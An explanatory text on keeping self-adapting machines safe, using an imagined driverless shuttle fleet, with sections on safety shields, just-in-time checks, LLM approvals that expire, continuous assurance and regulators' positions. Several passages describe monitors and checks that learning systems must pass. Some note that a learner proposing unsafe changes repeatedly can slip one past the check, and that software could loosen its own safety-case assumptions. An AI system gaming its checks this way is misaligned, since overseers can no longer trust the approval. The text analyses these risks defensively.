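With four free cells, the shuttle can try both holding its speed and braking, and learn which gives passengers a smoother ride, but with two it has no choice. Within this model, nothing the shuttle learns can make it hit the person, and an approver can check the whole table without knowing anything about the learner.

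The guarantee holds only for the model. Suppose wet leaves make the brakes fail for one step when the shuttle has two free cells and is moving at speed 2. It moves two cells and reaches the edge of the crossing still at speed 2. The brakes work in the next step, but they only reduce the speed to 1, and the shuttle moves onto the crossing. The guarantee also requires the shuttle to be in a safe state when it first detects the person. If someone appears from behind a van when the shuttle has no free cells left and is moving at speed 2, the list of allowed actions is empty.

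A real street has many more states than this one, so engineers have to leave out details, and each omission adds an assumption. The learner also gets no data on what would have happened after a blocked action, so it may be dangerous without its shield. The panel should therefore approve the learner and the shield only together.

### Checks before a change takes effect

Automatic checks can also examine each new version before it drives. In 2007 the computer scientist John Rushby proposed *just-in-time certification* for systems that adapt after deployment. As Eder and colleagues explain, assessors would check a behaviour fixed in advance against a set of safety requirements, and if software can do that check, it can also do it later, when the system adopts a new behaviour. Engineers derive a monitor from the requirements, and the monitor blocks any behaviour that violates them. The software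 needs to check only the behaviour the system is about to adopt, rather than the huge number it might have adopted.

Eder and colleagues apply the idea to factory robots that learn tasks from demonstrations. Safety guidance for such robots requires experts to assess each task in its finished form, which is impossible if a worker teaches the robot a new task during operation. Assessing the worker's demonstration is not enough, because the robot may move differently. In one experiment that Eder and colleagues cite, a robot learned to swing up a pendulum by watching a person, but its hand moved quite differently from the person's.

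A system can be certified this way only if software can test its safety requirements. Software can test whether an arm stays below a set speed near a person, but not whether the system recognises a person, for the reasons that made the shuttle's perception impossible to specify. Just-in-time checks are therefore better suited to a machine's movement than to its perception.

RoboSAPIENS, a European research project on robots that adapt themselves, is building a more elaborate version. It starts from a standard loop for self-adaptive software, which monitors the robot, analyses anomalies, plans a change and carries it out. The project adds a step called "Legitimate" between planning and execution. In this step, software checks the planned change through simulation, formal verification and, where necessary, experiments on the robot.

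A separate *trustworthiness checker* sits between the loop and the robot and applies elementary safety rules to every command. It must also confirm that the earlier verification took place, for example by examining a certificate. The project includes this checker because the earlier verification may have relied on incorrect information about the robot's situation. To learn how a new ship handles, for instance, the system needs to steer it in a zigzag, which is safe only if there is enough room. If the checks reject the proposed changes, engineers can still update the system by hand.

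The project's test cases include a robot that takes laptops apart and can change its tool when a screw sticks, a fleet of mobile factory robots, and a ship that predicts its own motion. The descriptions so far are of planned demonstrations, so they show how to arrange the checks but not how many dangerous changes those checks would stop.

The shuttles could go through a similar check at the depot every night. Suppose one in 1,000 nightly changes is harmful and the check catches 99% of those. The 100 shuttles would produce 36,500 changes a year, of which about 37 would be harmful, and the check would miss one roughly every three years. That change would affect only one shuttle, whereas a faulty fleet-wide release would affect them all. But all 100 shuttles could learn the same harmful behaviour on the same night, for example after the first snow.

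Repeated proposals also raise the chance that an unsafe change passes the check. Suppose one shuttle proposes a slightly unsafe change every night, and the check rejects each with 95% probability. After 60 nights, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%. This is another case of optional stopping, with the learner making the repeated attempts. A sensible rule would freeze a shuttle's learning after three rejections until a person has found the cause.

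### Approvals that expire

A correct approval can become wrong before the approved action is carried out. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) examines this problem in systems where a language model approves each action before software carries it out. The study used five simulators of computer systems, including a sensor network and a program that distributes jobs among servers. To isolate the effect of time, the researchers replaced the language model with a fixed rule that was always right, by its own standard, at the moment of checking. Eight simulation steps later, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approved actions were no longer acceptable, depending on the simulator.

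Their remedy estimates how long each approval will last:

lifetime in steps = distance from the safety limit ÷ recent change per step.

If an answer arrives too late, the system uses a fallback. This reduced the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. Stricter rules could also prevent expired approvals, but they lowered the system's average reward in the sensor network, the only simulator used to examine this trade-off. A method that ignored recent change lowered the reward from −960 to −1,050, and a fixed time limit lowered it to −1,200. The new method prevented all expired approvals in that simulator without lowering the reward.

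Shraga and colleagues call their method a heuristic rather than a guarantee, and it can fail when conditions change suddenly. Suppose a general-purpose model decides whether a waiting shuttle may pull out in front of a cyclist. The shuttle needs a gap of 9 metres, and the gap is now 12 metres and has been shrinking by 0.3 metres per step, so the approval should last 3/0.3 = 10 steps. If the model takes two seconds to answer and the shuttle acts every quarter of a second, the answer arrives after eight steps, in time. Now suppose the cyclist speeds up, and the gap starts to shrink by 0.9 metres per step. The method gives the latest change a weight of only 10%, so its average rises to 0.36 metres per step and the estimated lifetime falls only to eight steps. The real gap falls below 9 metres in the fourth step, before the answer arrives.

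Four real language models also approved actions in the sensor network. Between 11.5% and 36.8% of the approved actions were unacceptable eight steps later, but some of those approvals had been mistakes from the start. The remedy has not yet been tested on a language model's approvals, and none of this has been tested on vehicles.

Faster checking does not fully solve the problem, because where the last check takes place also matters. D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider an assembly line that an operator pauses to clear a jam while a command to restart it is already on its way. In their experiments, a check that used a copy of the line's status always left a gap, missing pauses that arrived between a few and more than 100 milliseconds after the command. The gap closed only when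 the controller that held the original status made the last check. The experiments used prototypes with software controllers, and D'Agati and colleagues don't claim that the prototypes certify safety.

Both studies concern single actions, but a nightly adaptation can expire in the same way. A change that passed at 2 am on data from a dry week may be wrong by 8 am if it is raining. Shraga and colleagues propose that every approval record what the checker examined, when the approval becomes invalid and what happens then. For the shuttle, the record might limit the new braking estimate to dry roads for seven days, after which the shuttle returns to the approved value.

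### Updating the safety case from field data

The safety case has to keep up as well. Burton and McDermid describe *continuous assurance*, in which the company states the assumptions behind its argument in measurable terms and uses data from the field to check whether they still hold. A runtime monitor deals with the danger in front of the shuttle, whereas continuous assurance looks for flaws in the argument that the shuttle is safe. They suggest observing the surroundings, the people who work with the system, the system itself and the safety case. An illustrative version for the shuttles has one row for each:

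| Assumption in the safety case | How the company checks it | Limit | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 40 people an hour use the school crossing | Fixed camera at the crossing | 50 an hour | Close route 4 until engineers have tested busier conditions |
| Remote operators step in about once per 1,000 km | Operators' log | Twice per 1,000 km | Stop the learning and look for the cause |
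| The monitor intervenes about once per 1,000 km | Monitor's log | Twice per 1,000 km | Return the shuttle to the approved version |
| The braking tests are recent | Date of the last test | Six months | Withdraw the claim until engineers repeat the test |

The fixed camera keeps the pedestrian count independent of the shuttle's own network, which may have learned to overlook children. Burton and McDermid admit that early warning signs are hard to define, and that companies may recognise many of them only after an incident. In 2023 they knew of no public data showing that the car industry worked this way.

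Software could update the numbers in the safety argument every night, but it could also keep the argument valid by loosening an assumption whenever the data contradicted it. The company should therefore let the software withdraw a claim or tighten a limit on its own, but require a person to approve any change that gives the shuttles more freedom.

### Supervision by exception or learning off the vehicle

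Many people who build self-adaptive software don't want a human to approve every change. Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation*, drew on a survey of 113 practitioners and on working sessions with 20 conference participants. They conclude that people in industry should supervise the process, because constant involvement would make them a bottleneck. The survey covered industrial software in general, where a bad adaptation may slow a website rather than injure someone. About 35% of the practitioners regularly had difficulties applying self-adaptation, and another 40% sometimes did. Among other things, practitioners wanted researchers to provide guarantees of trustworthiness.

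At five minutes per change, two full-time people could approve all 36,500 of the shuttles' changes, so the staff time required is a weaker objection to human approval than the quality of the review. The reviewers would be searching near-identical summaries for rare faults, and their signatures would make the changes look better examined than they were.

Supervision by exception avoids this, but it depends on the software that picks the exceptions. If the nightly check refers 1% of changes to a person, or one a day, the person has time to examine each one properly, but nobody sees the other 36,135 changes each year. If the person also examines one of those a day, chosen at random, and finds nothing wrong in a year, there could still be as many as about 300 harmful changes among them, by the rule of three. A clean random sample is therefore not enough to establish that the check is good, although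 finding harmful changes in the sample could reveal that it is poor.

Burton and McDermid think the right amount of self-adaptation depends on how closely a person can supervise the system. When a driver is supposed to notice and correct a car's mistakes, constant changes in its behaviour make this harder, so they recommend taking care when designing how much the car can adapt. Without close supervision, more self-adaptation may be acceptable or even necessary, because nobody else can respond to unexpected events. EASA (2026) warned other aviation authorities in September that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

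The alternative is to do the learning off the vehicle and put every change through a release. This is the better choice for the shuttle's perception. The shuttles return to a depot every night, so the company can collect all their recordings, retrain one network on 100 times as much data as any single shuttle has, and test one version instead of 100. Improvements reach the shuttles a few weeks later than they would with learning on board. Learning on board is more useful when the vehicles themselves differ, as with brake wear, or when a machine can't wait for a connection or a release.

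### What regulators allow

Aviation authorities are the most restrictive. The FAA still treats learning in operation as a research topic. It expects systems that learn this way to need safety assurance in their operating environment or in the learning process itself. They may also need new regulations, for example for active performance monitoring or repeated certification.

In Europe, EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that are "frozen" when the agency approves them. The agency proposed detailed specifications in November 2025. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it says that learning during operation is "not permitted in certified environments" and that new versions have to go through a controlled and documented change process. EASA presents this as a cautious position for the current stage. The specifications are not final. Comments closed in March 2026, and the agency still had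 to respond to them when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on the process. In June, EASA (2026) also proposed guidance that covers reinforcement learning, which need not happen in flight because developers can train a system by trial and error in a simulator and then freeze it.

Vehicle regulators have also reached a preliminary consensus against learning in operation, as mentioned in the first section. But Regulation No. 156 defines a software update as a package that brings software to a new version. A shuttle that changes its own parameters receives no package, so it is unclear whether the duty to assess updates would apply to it.

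The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires an outside assessment of safety components in robots and other machines if the components' behaviour evolves through machine learning. The manufacturer must set limits for the safety functions, and the machine may not change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if that could create a hazard. This is close to approving limits on how the machine may change. The RoboSAPIENS researchers read the older directive as banning any robot with a learned element in its control system, and they consider such a ban too strict.

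The FDA is more open to systems that learn in use. Its guidance on pre-approved change plans lets manufacturers propose changes that the software makes automatically, and changes that differ between hospitals or patients. A device with an authorised plan does not necessarily learn in use, since engineers may make all the changes.

No aviation authority appears to have approved a learning system of this kind for a safety-critical function in passenger aircraft, and no driverless vehicle in public service is publicly known to retrain its own driving network. But the FDA has cleared medical devices that adapt in a narrower way. One is the iLet insulin pump, cleared in 2023, which is safety-relevant because too much insulin can kill. It starts with only the patient's body weight and then adjusts its dosing to the patient's blood sugar.

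The Bionic Pancreas Research Group (2022) tested the pump in a 13-week trial of 326 people with type 1 diabetes. A measure of long-term blood sugar fell from 7.9% to 7.3% among people using the pump and stayed at 7.7% among those who kept their usual treatment. Severe episodes of low blood sugar occurred at a rate of 17.7 per 100 person-years with the pump and 10.8 with usual treatment. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase.

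The pump adjusts doses for one patient who has agreed to use it. A sensor measures the patient's blood sugar every few minutes, so it detects the fall if the pump learns a dose that is too high. A shuttle that learned only how its brakes wear would have similar feedback, because it can measure every stop. If it retrained its own pedestrian detector, it would lack this feedback, because its recordings contain no labels for people the detector missed.
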